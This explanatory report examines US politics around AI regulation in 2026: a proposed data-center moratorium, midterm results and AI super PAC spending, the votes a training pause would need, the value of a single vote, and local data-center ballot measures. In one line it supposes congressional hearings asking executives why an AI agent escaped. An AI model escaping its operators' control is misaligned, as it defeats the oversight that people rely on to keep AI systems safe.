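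Supporters answer that a few technology executives already hold this power. Sanders made this point when he announced the moratorium (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez named surveillance by immigration authorities and sexual deepfakes of women and children among the harms (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). These are real harms to people who did not choose them. But a construction freeze would do little about either, because the models that make deepfakes already exist and need few chips.

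The answer is stronger when the risk is extinction. If a company's system might kill everyone, its managers are risking the lives of people who own no shares in the company and have no contract with it. Voters can't remove those managers, but they can at least vote out a president who appoints a bad regulator.

Officials would still be involved in these decisions if the bill were rejected. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that Trump's June executive order set up a voluntary testing program that became a licensing system in practice. Besides the June restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, it reports that OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a few American companies at the government's request. In an op-ed published a month earlier, *AI doesn't need a regulator. It needs a referee* (2026), Liccardo complained that the Pentagon had removed Anthropic's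 model from its computers while the National Security Agency installed it on classified networks. Critics who fear a politicized department have the same reason to fear this arrangement. A narrow licensing law could reduce the government's discretion, but the Sanders–Casar bill, as its sponsors describe it, would leave the secretary a great deal.

A construction moratorium requires less judgment from officials, but it takes decisions away from local communities. Cato objects that towns are the best judges of whether a data center's taxes and jobs are worth its noise and water use, and that the federal government could later claim the same power over other kinds of construction. In Reason's article, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the bill "an outright declaration of war on computation in America." That overstates the effect of the bill, which would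 leave every existing data center running.

The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* partly answers Cato. It proposes a "time-bound" national moratorium to give states, towns and utility commissions time to write their own rules. It calls the Sanders bill a strong example, but that bill has no end date, so a town that had finished its rules and wanted a data center would still have to wait for Congress.

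## What did the 2026 US elections change?

Democrats will hold 260 of the 435 House seats when the new Congress meets in January 2027 (Lee, 2026, *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*). CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections* reports that Republicans have 173 and will probably win the two Louisiana runoffs on December 12. In the Senate, Democrats gained nine seats and will have 56 of 100. They will be able to investigate AI companies and block bills, but they cannot pass a limit on compute over President Trump's veto without dozens of Republican votes.

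### Winners with a record on AI

Two of the new House members, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, led work on their states' AI laws. Wiener wants safety standards that independent experts verify, fines for companies that violate them, and protection for whistleblowers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Rutinel wants independent reviews before major model releases, MeriTalk reports. Both proposals would regulate frontier models without limiting computing power.

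Two winners from Michigan would go further. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed wants to ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement and to create an independent safety agency. Representative-elect William Lawrence campaigned mainly against local data centers and called for a pause on AI development. They will have allies in Casar, Ansari and Representative Ro Khanna of California. Khanna co-sponsored the superintelligence ban and reportedly plans his own bill against models that can improve themselves.

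Many more Democrats campaigned against data centers or technology companies without proposing to limit training. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* that Gina Hinojosa in Texas and Sherrod Brown in Ohio used voters' unease about data centers to defeat Republican incumbents. Annie Andrews, who won a Senate seat in South Carolina, campaigned partly on protecting children online and keeping phones out of schools.

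### Where the money came from

Much of the AI money went through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not donate to candidates. Leading the Future, a network founded in 2025, favors light federal rules. Its main donors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A rival network, Public First, favors stricter rules. One of its groups, Public First Action, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News.

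Leading the Future spent at least $54 million on the elections and Public First spent more than $63 million, NDTV Profit reports. So the side that favors regulation spent more, and the AI company Anthropic provided much of its money. Anthropic may sincerely want stricter rules, but those rules would also give it an advantage over newer competitors.

Both networks were small relative to the election. Outside groups spent $4.0 billion on House and Senate races, according to PaidForPolitics' *2026 races* (2026), and the two networks together accounted for about 3% of that. Elon Musk gave $486 million, about four times as much as both networks combined.

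### Why win rates mislead

Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, and 41 of them (85%) had won when NDTV Profit counted, with two races still undecided. Public First backed 17 candidates, and 10 (59%) won. The difference in win rates does not by itself show that the industry's money worked better.

But a group can get a high win rate by backing people who would have won anyway. Suppose that 40 of the 48 candidates had a 97% chance without any help, and that the other eight had a 30% chance. The expected number of winners is

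40 × 0.97 + 8 × 0.30 = 41.2

These chances are invented, but they show that advertising with no effect could produce Leading the Future's record. Miller and colleagues report that the candidates it supported in the general election were mostly in safe seats. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reports that the group lost most of its competitive races, including House races in North Carolina and Montana, and had spent over $500,000 on each of those two.

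By contrast, only two of the 40 candidates Musk backed with at least $100,000 won, according to Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk gave super PACs $486 million to back Republican candidates*. His largest contribution, at least $215 million, supported Ken Paxton's Senate campaign in Texas, and Paxton got just under 43% of the vote. Musk backed Republicans in a very bad year for the party, so his record doesn't prove that money is useless either.

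A win rate also ignores how much a group spent on each race. Public First spent $15 million, almost a quarter of its total, on one candidate who lost, but that loss counts as only one of its seven defeats. White's *Election results*, a tracker of crypto and AI money, shows that super PACs achieved their goal in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats, or 91%. Yet only 72% of the $133.8 million they spent on those primaries was on the winning side, because they failed more often in the expensive races.

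Winners also don't necessarily support the group's agenda. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and came out for state AI regulations that the group's funders oppose. Some of its ads barely mentioned AI. One called the congressional candidate Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned only technology investment to "defeat China" (Texas Tribune, 2026), so voters who liked it weren't endorsing a policy on frontier models.

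### The Alex Bores primary

The most expensive fight between the two networks was a Democratic primary in Manhattan on June 23, 2026. Alex Bores, a state legislator who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, ran for Congress on mandatory incident reports, independent safety tests and a possible kill switch. He later added a tax on AI to fund direct payments to the public. Leading the Future entered the race against him in November 2025, and he was the only candidate it had opposed by the time of the primary.

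Leading the Future's ads attacked Bores for having worked at the data-analysis company Palantir and for taking donations from its employees, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*. Joe Lonsdale, one of the group's backers, co-founded Palantir. So the ads are probably better evidence of what Manhattan Democrats dislike than of the group's objections to Bores.

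The spending was roughly as follows, using Transformer's figures:

| Spender | Side | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Against Bores | Over $8 million |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC (Public First) | For Bores | Over $13 million |
| You Can Push Back (crypto executive Chris Larsen) | For Bores | $3.3 million |
| DREAM NYC (AI workers and safety advocates) | For Bores | $2.5 million |
| Michael Bloomberg, former mayor | For Micah Lasher | At least $10 million |

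Arizona Capitol Times (2026) also puts outside help from the three pro-Bores groups at nearly $19 million. The usual total of $27 million for the race leaves out Bloomberg. Including him, each side had between $18 million and $19 million of outside help, so neither had a clear advantage.

Lasher beat Bores 39% to 35%, with 87% of the votes counted. The rest went to several other candidates, including the Trump critic George Conway and Jack Schlossberg, a member of the Kennedy family. If 100,000 people voted, Lasher won by about 4,000 votes, and the AI groups spent about $270 per voter.

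The simplest explanation is that Lasher was the favorite from the start. He had worked for Jerrold Nadler, who had held the seat for 34 years, and for Governor Kathy Hochul. Both endorsed him, according to Our Town Downtown's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Dem Nomination in Crowded Race*. When Leading the Future entered the race, the prediction market Kalshi gave Lasher a 61% chance of winning and Bores 10%.

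The attack may have helped Bores by making him famous. His chance of winning on Kalshi, a prediction market, rose to 31% by the day before the vote. An independent poll in April had him nine points behind, while polls in May showed a gap of four points or less, and some had him ahead. He received a lot of favorable national coverage, and the attack led AI safety groups to spend money supporting him. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) argues more broadly that the industry's spending made AI more visible to voters.

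But Bores might have risen further without $8 million of hostile ads. The support could also have hurt him, because Leading the Future attacked him for taking it, and Lasher told voters he wouldn't take his cues from either of the "two big AI companies". With so many influences at once, we can't tell from the result what effect the ads had.

It is even harder to tell whether the campaign frightened other politicians. Transformer compares it with the crypto industry's super PAC, Fairshake, which spent over $40 million against Sherrod Brown in 2024 to show what happens to critics. If the attack on Bores worked the same way, the evidence would be bills that legislators never introduced. The campaign certainly cost Leading the Future donations. NDTV Profit reports that Brockman backed out of a second $25 million donation after protests from OpenAI employees, and that the investor Ron Conway,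 the group's only named Democratic funder, said he would not give again.

The industry didn't get an ally in return, either. Lasher supports a national moratorium on data-center construction.

### Do the ads work?

Field experiments give better evidence than a single race. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman analyzed 49 experiments in which campaigns contacted some voters, chosen at random, and not others. Their best estimate was that contact had no effect on which candidate people chose in general elections. Most voters already know which party they prefer, and a leaflet doesn't change their preference.

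Kalla and Broockman did find effects in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't rely on party labels. Television advertising seems to have a small effect in general elections too. In *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw (2022) found that this effect was larger for lower offices than for the presidency. An AI group that wants to change who sits in Congress should therefore spend its money in primaries, as both networks mostly did.

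South Carolina fits this pattern and was the AI super PACs' biggest bet in the general election, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Miller and colleagues report that a group close to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million in the final weeks on the Republican senator Darline Graham. Other reports give lower totals, probably because they count fewer of the affiliated committees. Graham lost with 46.5% of the vote in a state that Trump had won by 18 points two years earlier. The Republican share fell by roughly 12 points, far more than late advertising could be expected to reverse.

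Graham's defeat is weak evidence of how data centers affected the election, because Republicans also lost in places where the industry spent nothing. Brad Carson, who helps lead Public First, said the defeat showed that "being pro-data center can't help you."

Representative Jimmy Gomez of California lost after Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that favors regulation, spent over $1 million against him. Gomez is a Democrat, so the national swing toward his party can't explain his defeat. The ads against him may have contributed, though incumbents also lose for local reasons.

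### How much of the result was about AI?

AI probably explains little of the Democrats' gains in the House. Exit polls in CBS News' *Democrats reach historic House majority not seen since 1992* show that voters who thought the economy was bad, and those whose finances had worsened over two years, chose Democrats for the House. Trump had also started a war with Iran in February that drove up gas prices, according to *North Carolina win gives Democrats biggest US House majority since early 1990s* (2026). Democrats have gained 46 House seats, compared with 40 in Trump's first midterm in 2018, when hardly anyone was voting on AI.

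Exit polls can't show how many votes AI and data centers changed. Neither can a list of winners who attacked data centers, because Democrats won with all kinds of messages in 2026. A better test would be to compare the vote gains of Democrats who campaigned on data centers with those of similar Democrats who didn't.

AI could still have decided a few seats. In Minnesota's 1st district, the Democrat won by just over 300 votes out of more than 320,000, so any issue that moved one voter in a thousand could have decided the race.

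Democratic leaders don't seem to think they won because of AI. Their agenda for the first 100 days focuses on the cost of living, with early votes on Medicaid and health insurance tax credits, according to The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026). But many politicians now believe that siding with the AI industry is politically dangerous, and that belief could affect how they vote even if it is mistaken.

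### From bill to law

If Casar and Sanders reintroduce their pause on training in January, it will first have to get through committees in both chambers. Each committee's chair decides whether a bill gets a hearing and a vote, so one unsympathetic Democrat could hold it up. In the Senate, the bill would probably go to the Commerce Committee, and Cantwell, its likely chair, has proposed audits rather than a cap. House members can force a bill out of committee if 218 of them sign a petition, but that rarely works.

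The table shows the votes at each later step if everyone votes and no Democrat defects.

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats have | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 260 | 0 |
| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Pass the Senate | 51 | 56 | 0 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

Democrats could pass the bill in the House even without 42 of their own members. After the election, a spokesman for Leading the Future stressed that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. For a bill that Trump opposes, though, the veto is the bigger obstacle. Four Republican senators might agree to end a filibuster, but overriding a veto would require 41 Republicans across both chambers to defy a president of their own party.

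Democrats probably won't all support a training cap. National Law Review describes disagreements over licensing, federal charters, liability and taxes, and Leading the Future has supported several Democrats who favor a lighter approach. If 20 House Democrats and six Democratic senators opposed the cap, its supporters would need 10 Republican senators to end a filibuster. To override a veto, they would need 17 Republican senators and 50 House Republicans, but even Hawley wants tests and liability instead of a cap.

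This is why money in safe seats may be better spent than it looks. To block a bill without a majority, Leading the Future needs only a few Democrats to hesitate and most Republicans to stay loyal.

Democrats could abolish the filibuster for ordinary bills with a simple majority, but that would achieve little while Trump can veto those bills. A special budget procedure already lets tax and spending bills pass the Senate with 51 votes. Leading Democrats on the tax-writing committees want to tax AI and data centers and to reduce "bonus depreciation", which lets companies deduct the cost of equipment early. Higher taxes would slow data center construction somewhat by making it more expensive, but Trump could veto a budget bill too.

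A national limit on compute is therefore very unlikely before a new president takes office in January 2029. A serious AI accident could change that, particularly if it persuaded Trump to support a limit or frightened enough Republicans into supporting one.

### What a majority can do without the president

Committees can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without Trump's approval. They could demand the results of internal safety tests, or ask executives under oath why an agent escaped. A company that refused would risk a contempt citation, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and a lawsuit could take months. Hearings don't stop a training run, but they can produce the evidence that a later law would need and embarrass companies that misled the public.

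The new majority can also block bills. The industry wants Congress to override ("preempt") state AI laws with lighter federal rules. According to National Law Review, this is now far less likely, because Democrats generally want federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed. Congress will therefore probably leave the laws in California, New York and Illinois in place. This may be the election's most valuable result for people who want AI regulation.

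Congress can put pressure on a president by attaching provisions, known as riders, to bills he would find very hard to veto, such as the annual defense bill or government funding bills. If Trump vetoed one, he would have to defend the loss of everything else in it. This works best for modest measures with support in both parties, such as the chip-export restrictions in this year's defense bill. A pause on training would be much harder to add, because many members would rather drop it than risk the whole bill.

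Several AI measures have Republican support, including the Kill Switch Act, Hawley's liability bills and the FRONTIER Act, which now has 11 co-sponsors from both parties. The clearest evidence of this support is the Senate's 73 to 25 vote on November 9 to advance the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a bill on permits and electricity that needed 60 votes. It would direct federal regulators to protect customers from the costs of supplying data centers. Crowell & Moring note that senators can still amend it before the final vote. If the bill works, it might weaken support for a construction freeze.

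### The state of play in early December

Democrats hadn't yet agreed on who in Congress should lead on AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is in line to become Speaker of the House, declined in October to rule out a special AI panel. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee chairs lobbied against it because they would lose some of their authority. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen wanted a joint committee on AI, but on December 1 he lost the contest for party leader to Chuck Schumer, who hasn't given his view. Without a single committee in charge, a broad AI bill could spend months moving between committees.

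More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. It plans to help write bills and to find out quickly what happened after an AI system malfunctions or is compromised. A caucus can't issue subpoenas, so it would depend on companies and officials to answer its questions.

The most important negotiation was over the FRONTIER Act. Trahan was rewriting it to override only state laws weaker than its own rules, to require more incident reports and to add audits of recursive self-improvement. Her Republican co-author, Obernolte, hadn't accepted the changes, and she was considering going ahead without him. A stronger bill could pass the House on Democratic votes alone, but it would need the support of at least four Republican senators to reach a final vote, and then Trump's signature. Both would be harder to get without Obernolte.

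## How much can one vote do?

No single vote was decisive even in Minnesota's 1st district, which the Democrat won by just over 300 votes in November 2026. But voters can't know the margin in advance, so a person deciding whether to vote has to estimate from the forecasts how likely everyone else is to split evenly. In a close House race, the chance is about 1 in 30,000. The chance that the same vote changes federal law on AI is thousands of times smaller, but such a law could affect so many people that the vote may still be worth casting.

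### The chance of a tie

A forecast for a two-candidate race consists of an expected vote share and a measure of its uncertainty. If the expected share is 50% and the standard deviation is 4 percentage points, a candidate has about a two-in-three chance of finishing between 46% and 54%. The probability density measures how likely the result is to fall near a given share. A density of 10 at 50% means roughly a 10% chance of finishing between 49.5% and 50.5%.

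If N other people vote, that one-point range contains about N ÷ 100 possible vote counts, and only one of them is an exact tie. So the chance d that one more vote is decisive is

d ≈ f(0.5) ÷ N

where f(0.5) is the density at 50%. For a bell-shaped forecast with expected share m and standard deviation s,

f(0.5) ≈ (0.4 ÷ s) × e^(−(m − 0.5)² ÷ 2s²)

| Race | Votes | Expected share | Standard deviation | Density at 50% | Chance of a decisive vote |
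|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close House race | 300,000 | 50% | 4 points | 10 | 1 in 30,000 |
| Safe House seat | 300,000 | 65% | 4 points | 0.009 | 1 in 34 million |
| Close primary | 80,000 | 50% | 8 points | 5 | 1 in 16,000 |

Primaries are harder to forecast, which spreads the probability over more outcomes and halves the density. But they also have fewer voters, which raises the chance that one vote decides the result by more than the lower density reduces it.

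The figure for the safe seat depends heavily on how accurate forecasts are assumed to be. If forecasts for such seats miss by 6 points instead of 4, the chance that one vote decides the result rises from 1 in 34 million to about 1 in 1 million, while in the close race it only falls to 1 in 45,000. A vote in a safe seat is very unlikely to decide the result, but the chance can't be stated more precisely than that.

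Officials usually settle a tied election by lot. In Mount Dora, Florida, a city council candidate won in 2014 when someone drew the candidate's name from a hat, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *One Vote Can Make a Difference* (2015). A vote that breaks a tie therefore raises the candidate's chance of winning from 50% to 100%. If the number of other voters is odd, the vote can instead turn a one-vote loss into a tie, which raises the chance from zero to 50%. So voting in the close House race, rather than staying home, raises the candidate's chance of winning by half of d, or 1 in 60,000.

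Some people object that courts and recounts decide elections this close. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, answers in *If you care about social impact, why is voting important?* that each extra vote still makes a candidate a little more likely to avoid a recount or to win one. The total influence of a vote stays the same, but it is spread over many narrow margins instead of one.

### How the formula compares with real elections

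A presidential vote is decisive only if the voter's state is tied and the winner needs that state. *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (Gelman, Silver and Edlin, 2009) estimated both probabilities from polls a week before the 2008 election. It put the average American's chance of casting a decisive vote at 1 in 60 million. In New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, the chance was about 1 in 10 million.

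These numbers fit the formula. In a state with 2.5 million votes where the forecast is even, the chance of a tie is about 1 in 250,000. For one vote to have a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the presidency, the tied state would have to decide the outcome about one time in 40, which is believable for a swing state. 80,000 Hours reports that Gelman's model gave odds of 1 in 100 trillion in a safe state such as California.

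Other researchers counted past elections decided by one vote. *The Empirical Frequency of a Pivotal Vote* (Mulligan and Hunter, 2003) found that one in every 89,000 votes in congressional elections went to a candidate who tied or won by a single vote. In elections for state legislatures it was one in 15,000. The congressional figure is lower than the 1 in 30,000 for a close race, as expected, because it averages close races with safe ones. Very few large elections end that way, so these counts depend on a handful of cases. To use more cases, some researchers count every election decided by fewer than 100 votes as a hundredth of a decisive one.

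The Minnesota result is also about what one would expect. A race with 320,000 votes that is forecast to be even has roughly a 1% chance of being decided by fewer than 300 votes. If 40 House races were forecast to be even in each election, one would be decided by that margin every two or three elections on average.

### Why some estimates are almost zero

Philosophers long thought that the chance of casting a decisive vote was too small to matter. Many relied on a model that treats each voter as a toss of a slightly biased coin. Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky used it in *Democracy and Decision* (1993), and Jason Brennan applied it in 2011 to an imagined candidate whose victory would be worth $33 billion to the public. If there were 122 million voters, each with a 50.5% chance of supporting her, one more vote for her would be worth $4.77 × 10^−2650.

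*Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome* (Barnett 2020) shows the flaw in this model, which treats voters as coins whose bias is known exactly. Over 122 million flips, luck cancels out almost perfectly. The standard deviation of the candidate's share is about 0.005 percentage points, so luck would practically never erase a half-point margin on either side of 50%. Real forecasts miss by whole points because forecasters don't know how biased the coins are. The model's estimates are not much use for making decisions, since changing each voter's chance from 50.5% to exactly 50% raises the estimated value of a vote to over $1 million.

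If we assume a more realistic standard deviation of 4 points and treat the election as a single national count, the vote in Brennan's example has a 1 in 12 million chance of being decisive. If we halve that chance to account for ties, the vote is worth about $1,300 to the public.

Barnett also derives a minimum that doesn't require a bell curve. Take a race with a million other voters in which the underdog has a 10% chance. When favorites lose, they usually lose narrowly: in Senate races from 2010 to 2018, the polling leader lost twelve times and came within ten points in eleven of them. Barnett assumes only that this happens at least half the time, so the favorite has at least a 5% chance of finishing between 45% and 50%. That range contains 50,000 possible counts. An exact tie is at least as likely as any of the others, because it is closest to the forecast. Its chance is therefore at least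 5% ÷ 50,000, or 1 in a million. In general,

d ≥ 10u ÷ N

where u is the underdog's chance of winning. Toby Ord derived a weaker minimum, 2u ÷ N, from the single assumption that the forecast has one peak, as Gelman (2024), in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive*, reports.

Jason Brennan had complained on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2012) that Gelman's side never explained where the coin-toss calculation went wrong. Barnett's explanation seems to settle that point for competitive races, but it doesn't help people in safe seats, where u is close to zero.

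### From a seat in Congress to a law

The choice of a member of Congress affects whether compute is limited only if the two candidates differ on the issue and the winner's vote decides whether a bill becomes law. There are no published estimates of how likely either condition is, so the numbers below are guesses.

Say there is a 50% chance that the candidates would vote differently on a pause in large training runs. The formula for a tied election can also estimate how often one member decides a House vote. If the forecast for the bill is even and could easily be off by 20 members, the chance is about 0.4 ÷ 20, or 2%. The Senate and the president must also agree. Under President Trump that is close to impossible, but give it 5% to allow for a new president in 2029. One House seat then decides the law with a chance of 2% × 5%, or 1 in 1,000. For a single vote in a close race, the whole chain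 comes to

1/60,000 × 1/2 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 120 million

Someone who voted in such a race every two years would change the law, on average, once in 240 million years.

### Can such a small chance be worth an hour?

For a purely selfish voter it can't. If the better candidate is worth $500 to each citizen, a 1 in 60,000 chance of electing her is worth less than a cent to the person voting. The case for voting is different for people who care about others, as Aaron Edlin, Gelman and Noah Kaplan argued in 2007. In a larger electorate one vote is less likely to be decisive, but the result affects more people, and the two effects roughly cancel. Barnett writes the condition as

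½ × d × b × N > c

where b is the average benefit per citizen, N the number of citizens, and c the cost of voting. If d is at least 1/N, voting is worthwhile whenever b is more than twice c. Barnett notes that the US government collects about $10,000 per citizen each year. A president who spent it 5% more effectively would be worth $500 a head, far more than twice the cost of an hour at the polls for most people.

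The same method works for a two-year pause on AI. With the invented inputs from the discussion of costs, the pause would save a net 6 million expected lives on favorable assumptions and lose a net total of about 11 million on unfavorable ones.

| Race | Chance that one vote changes the law | Expected lives, if favorable | Expected lives, if unfavorable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close House race | 1 in 120 million | +0.05 | −0.09 |
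| Safe House seat | 1 in 136 billion | +0.00004 | −0.00008 |
| Close primary in a safe seat | 1 in 64 million | +0.09 | −0.17 |

On the favorable assumptions, twenty votes in a close House race save one life on average, which is a very large benefit for twenty hours of effort. But if a pause would do more harm than good, those votes do harm in the same proportion.

The value of a vote depends on the voter's judgment. According to 80,000 Hours, a voter who is 75% sure which candidate is better gets half the value of one who is certain, and a voter who is 50% sure gets none. In a close race, about half the voters disagree with any given choice, which is a reason for doubt. 80,000 Hours responds that many voters know little about politics (in 2014 only 38% knew which party controlled the House), so a few hours of reading gives a real advantage. This response works less well for a pause on AI,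 because experts who have read extensively about it still disagree.

In Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *It’s EA to Say Voting Is EA Even Though It Isn’t EA*, Jason Brennan criticizes effective altruists (people who try to do the most good with their time and money) for guessing how much better one candidate is instead of measuring it. That criticism applies to the table above. An article from the Georgetown Institute for the Study of Markets and Ethics recommends working on Election Day and donating the pay, which it claims would do "thousands of times more good than any voter." If a charity saves a life for $5,000, donating a day's pay of $200 saves 0.04 lives. On the favorable assumptions, that is about a thousand times as much good as voting in a safe seat and slightly less than voting in a close one. Most people can vote and still work that day.

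Others can't take odds of 1 in 120 million seriously. Barnett admits to feeling this way in the voting booth, but repeats a reply from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A nuclear reactor has many parts, so if engineers ignored every one-in-a-million daily chance that a part would fail catastrophically, a disaster would follow fairly soon. A voter is in a similar position, as one of many people facing the same choice. Still, estimating the value of a vote means multiplying a tiny chance by an enormous and uncertain benefit, and people who distrust that kind of arithmetic have good reason to give voting less weight than a donation with measured results.

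### One vote covers every issue

A ballot doesn't record why a voter chose a candidate. Someone who votes for a candidate because of her position on AI also supports her positions on abortion, taxes and war, and the candidate may never learn that AI was the reason.

To compare issues, a voter can multiply the stakes of each by the chance that this official will decide it. A member of the next House has perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance of deciding a pause on training. For a health insurance bill that the Senate and president are as likely as not to accept, the chance is 2% × 50%, or 1 in 100. A voter who picks the candidate who is worse on health insurance but better on AI therefore gives up ten times as much influence as he gains, which makes sense only if he thinks the pause matters more than ten times as much. People who fear extinction do think so, but someone who worries mainly about local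 electricity bills probably shouldn't choose a candidate based on a training cap alone.

Candidates' vagueness about AI further reduces the value of a vote. If both promise to "regulate AI responsibly", the chance that they would vote differently on it in office may be closer to 5% than to 50%. At 5%, a citizen's vote has a tenth of the expected effect on AI that it would have at 50%, however close the race is. Winners can also change their minds once in office.

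### Where a vote counts for more

In a safe district, the dominant party's primary usually decides who goes to Congress. One vote there has about a 1 in 34 million chance of deciding the November election, compared with 1 in 16,000 for an evenly matched primary. The same hour of a voter's time is therefore about two thousand times as likely to decide the result if spent on the primary. In states with closed primaries, only registered party members can vote in them, so some voters would have to change their registration first.

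Bundling is also less of a problem in primaries, because candidates of the same party tend to agree on most other issues. But they may agree on AI too. In the Manhattan primary that Alex Bores lost, the winner supported a national moratorium on data-center construction. A vote for a candidate with no chance of finishing first or second has almost no effect on who wins.

Votes can also matter without changing the winner, because politicians study margins. Suppose that 8,000 extra votes for a losing candidate who ran on limiting compute would have a 20% chance of persuading the winner to support a limit. On average, each of those votes would add 1 in 40,000 to that chance. That is nearly as much as the 1 in 32,000 chance of changing the winner of the close primary, and it doesn't require a close race. The 20% is a guess, and the winner has to believe that AI was the reason for the votes.

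Exit polls give politicians some of the reasons behind people's votes, which ballots don't record. A pollster might ask a few thousand voters about data centers, for example. These polls leave out people who didn't vote, and their usefulness depends on how the questions are worded. Politicians could learn little about support for a cap on training from the 2026 question about data centers.

### Does policy follow public opinion?

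If politicians followed opinion closely, it would matter less who won, because both candidates would adopt popular positions. Voters would then have influence even in districts where nobody could cast a decisive vote.

In the best-known study of public influence on policy, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared government decisions on 1,779 policy issues from 1981 to 2002 with what average citizens, affluent citizens and interest groups had wanted. They concluded that the average American's preferences have a "near-zero, statistically non-significant impact" once the other groups' wishes are taken into account, according to the USC Bedrosian Center's *Effect of Average American on U.S. Government’s Policies*. They found that affluent people and business groups had substantial influence.

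Critics replied that the rich and the middle class mostly want the same things. Winship, in *There Are Really Few Disagreements Between Classes*, reports that the correlation between their preferences in the study's data is 0.78, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found that the two groups agreed on more than 90% of issues and that the rich won 53% of the disagreements. Across 1,779 issues, that means the rich won at most about 94 disagreements and the middle class about 84. Enns, in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, adds that even when the two groups support a policy to different degrees, the outcome is about what one would expect if politicians listened only to the middle class.

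The critics show that ordinary people often get the policies they want, but not that the government acts because ordinary people want them. The same policies would result if it listened only to the rich. The dispute therefore leaves open how much a change in average voters' opinions would achieve on its own.

State policies give a clearer test, because opinion differs between states on the same question. Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips, in *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), estimated support for 39 policies in each state. States where a policy was more popular were much more likely to have it, but policy matched the majority's view only about half the time. It matched more often on issues that received more public attention. This is somewhat encouraging for people who want AI rules, since AI rose among voters' priorities during 2026.

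Even a government that followed public opinion perfectly might not limit compute, because the polls show less support for a ban on data centers than for milder measures. A responsive Congress would be more likely to require safety tests and set rules on electricity costs than to pass a ban.

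## What can voters decide in their own towns and states?

On November 3, 2026, people in ten states voted directly on data center measures. One vote is much more likely to decide such a measure than a pause that has to pass Congress. Janesville, Wisconsin, counted 26,711 votes on its measure. If forecasters had expected an even split, with a standard deviation of 8 points, one more vote would have had about a 1 in 11,000 chance of changing the result, compared with 1 in 120 million for the pause. But a local vote only determines what companies may build in one place.

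### Local powers over data centers

Towns and counties control land use. A developer who wants to build on farmland usually needs the council to rezone it, and in some places residents can petition for a vote to cancel the rezoning. A council can also attach conditions to a permit. The AI Now Institute's *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit* (2026), which opponents of data centers wrote for local campaigns, lists conditional permits, noise limits, water protection and temporary moratoriums.

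Limits on water use can work as a ban on data centers. One Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

Local governments also grant tax breaks. In early 2026, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted 2,710 to 1,371 to require the city to get their approval for tax districts worth over $10 million, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. Towns have little control over electricity, because state commissions set most utility rates and oversee the grid.

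Citizens often fail to get a measure onto the ballot. Ballotpedia reports that the town clerk in Marana, Arizona, rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petitions lacked legal descriptions of the land. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that voters could not hold a referendum on a data center's tax incentives. The council in Mason, Michigan, canceled a vote by repealing the ordinance that residents were challenging. The mayor pointed out that the council could pass the ordinance again at its next meeting.

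### How many measures passed?

Press reports put the number of wins for data center restrictions in the midterms between 33 and 44. The lowest figure comes from *Data Centers on the Ballot*, a tracker run by the polling firm Redbud Consulting. It listed 45 measures and had recorded 33 wins by early Wednesday morning, while votes were still coming in, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. The firm later put the number at 44, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026).

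Ballotpedia's count, the best documented, covers 41 measures, and the side that wanted limits won 40 of them. Bonatesta (2026) breaks the count down by type in *Voters favored limiting data center development*. Redbud's list is longer, probably because Redbud also drew on county election offices and local news.

| What voters did | Measures |
|---|---|
| Approved a full ban | 5 |
| Approved a partial ban, such as a size limit | 12 |
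| Approved a six-month moratorium | 3 |
| Approved zoning rules, voter-approval rules or financial guarantees | 5 |
| Refused a rezoning or another permission | 6 |
| Opposed data centers in a non-binding vote | 9 |

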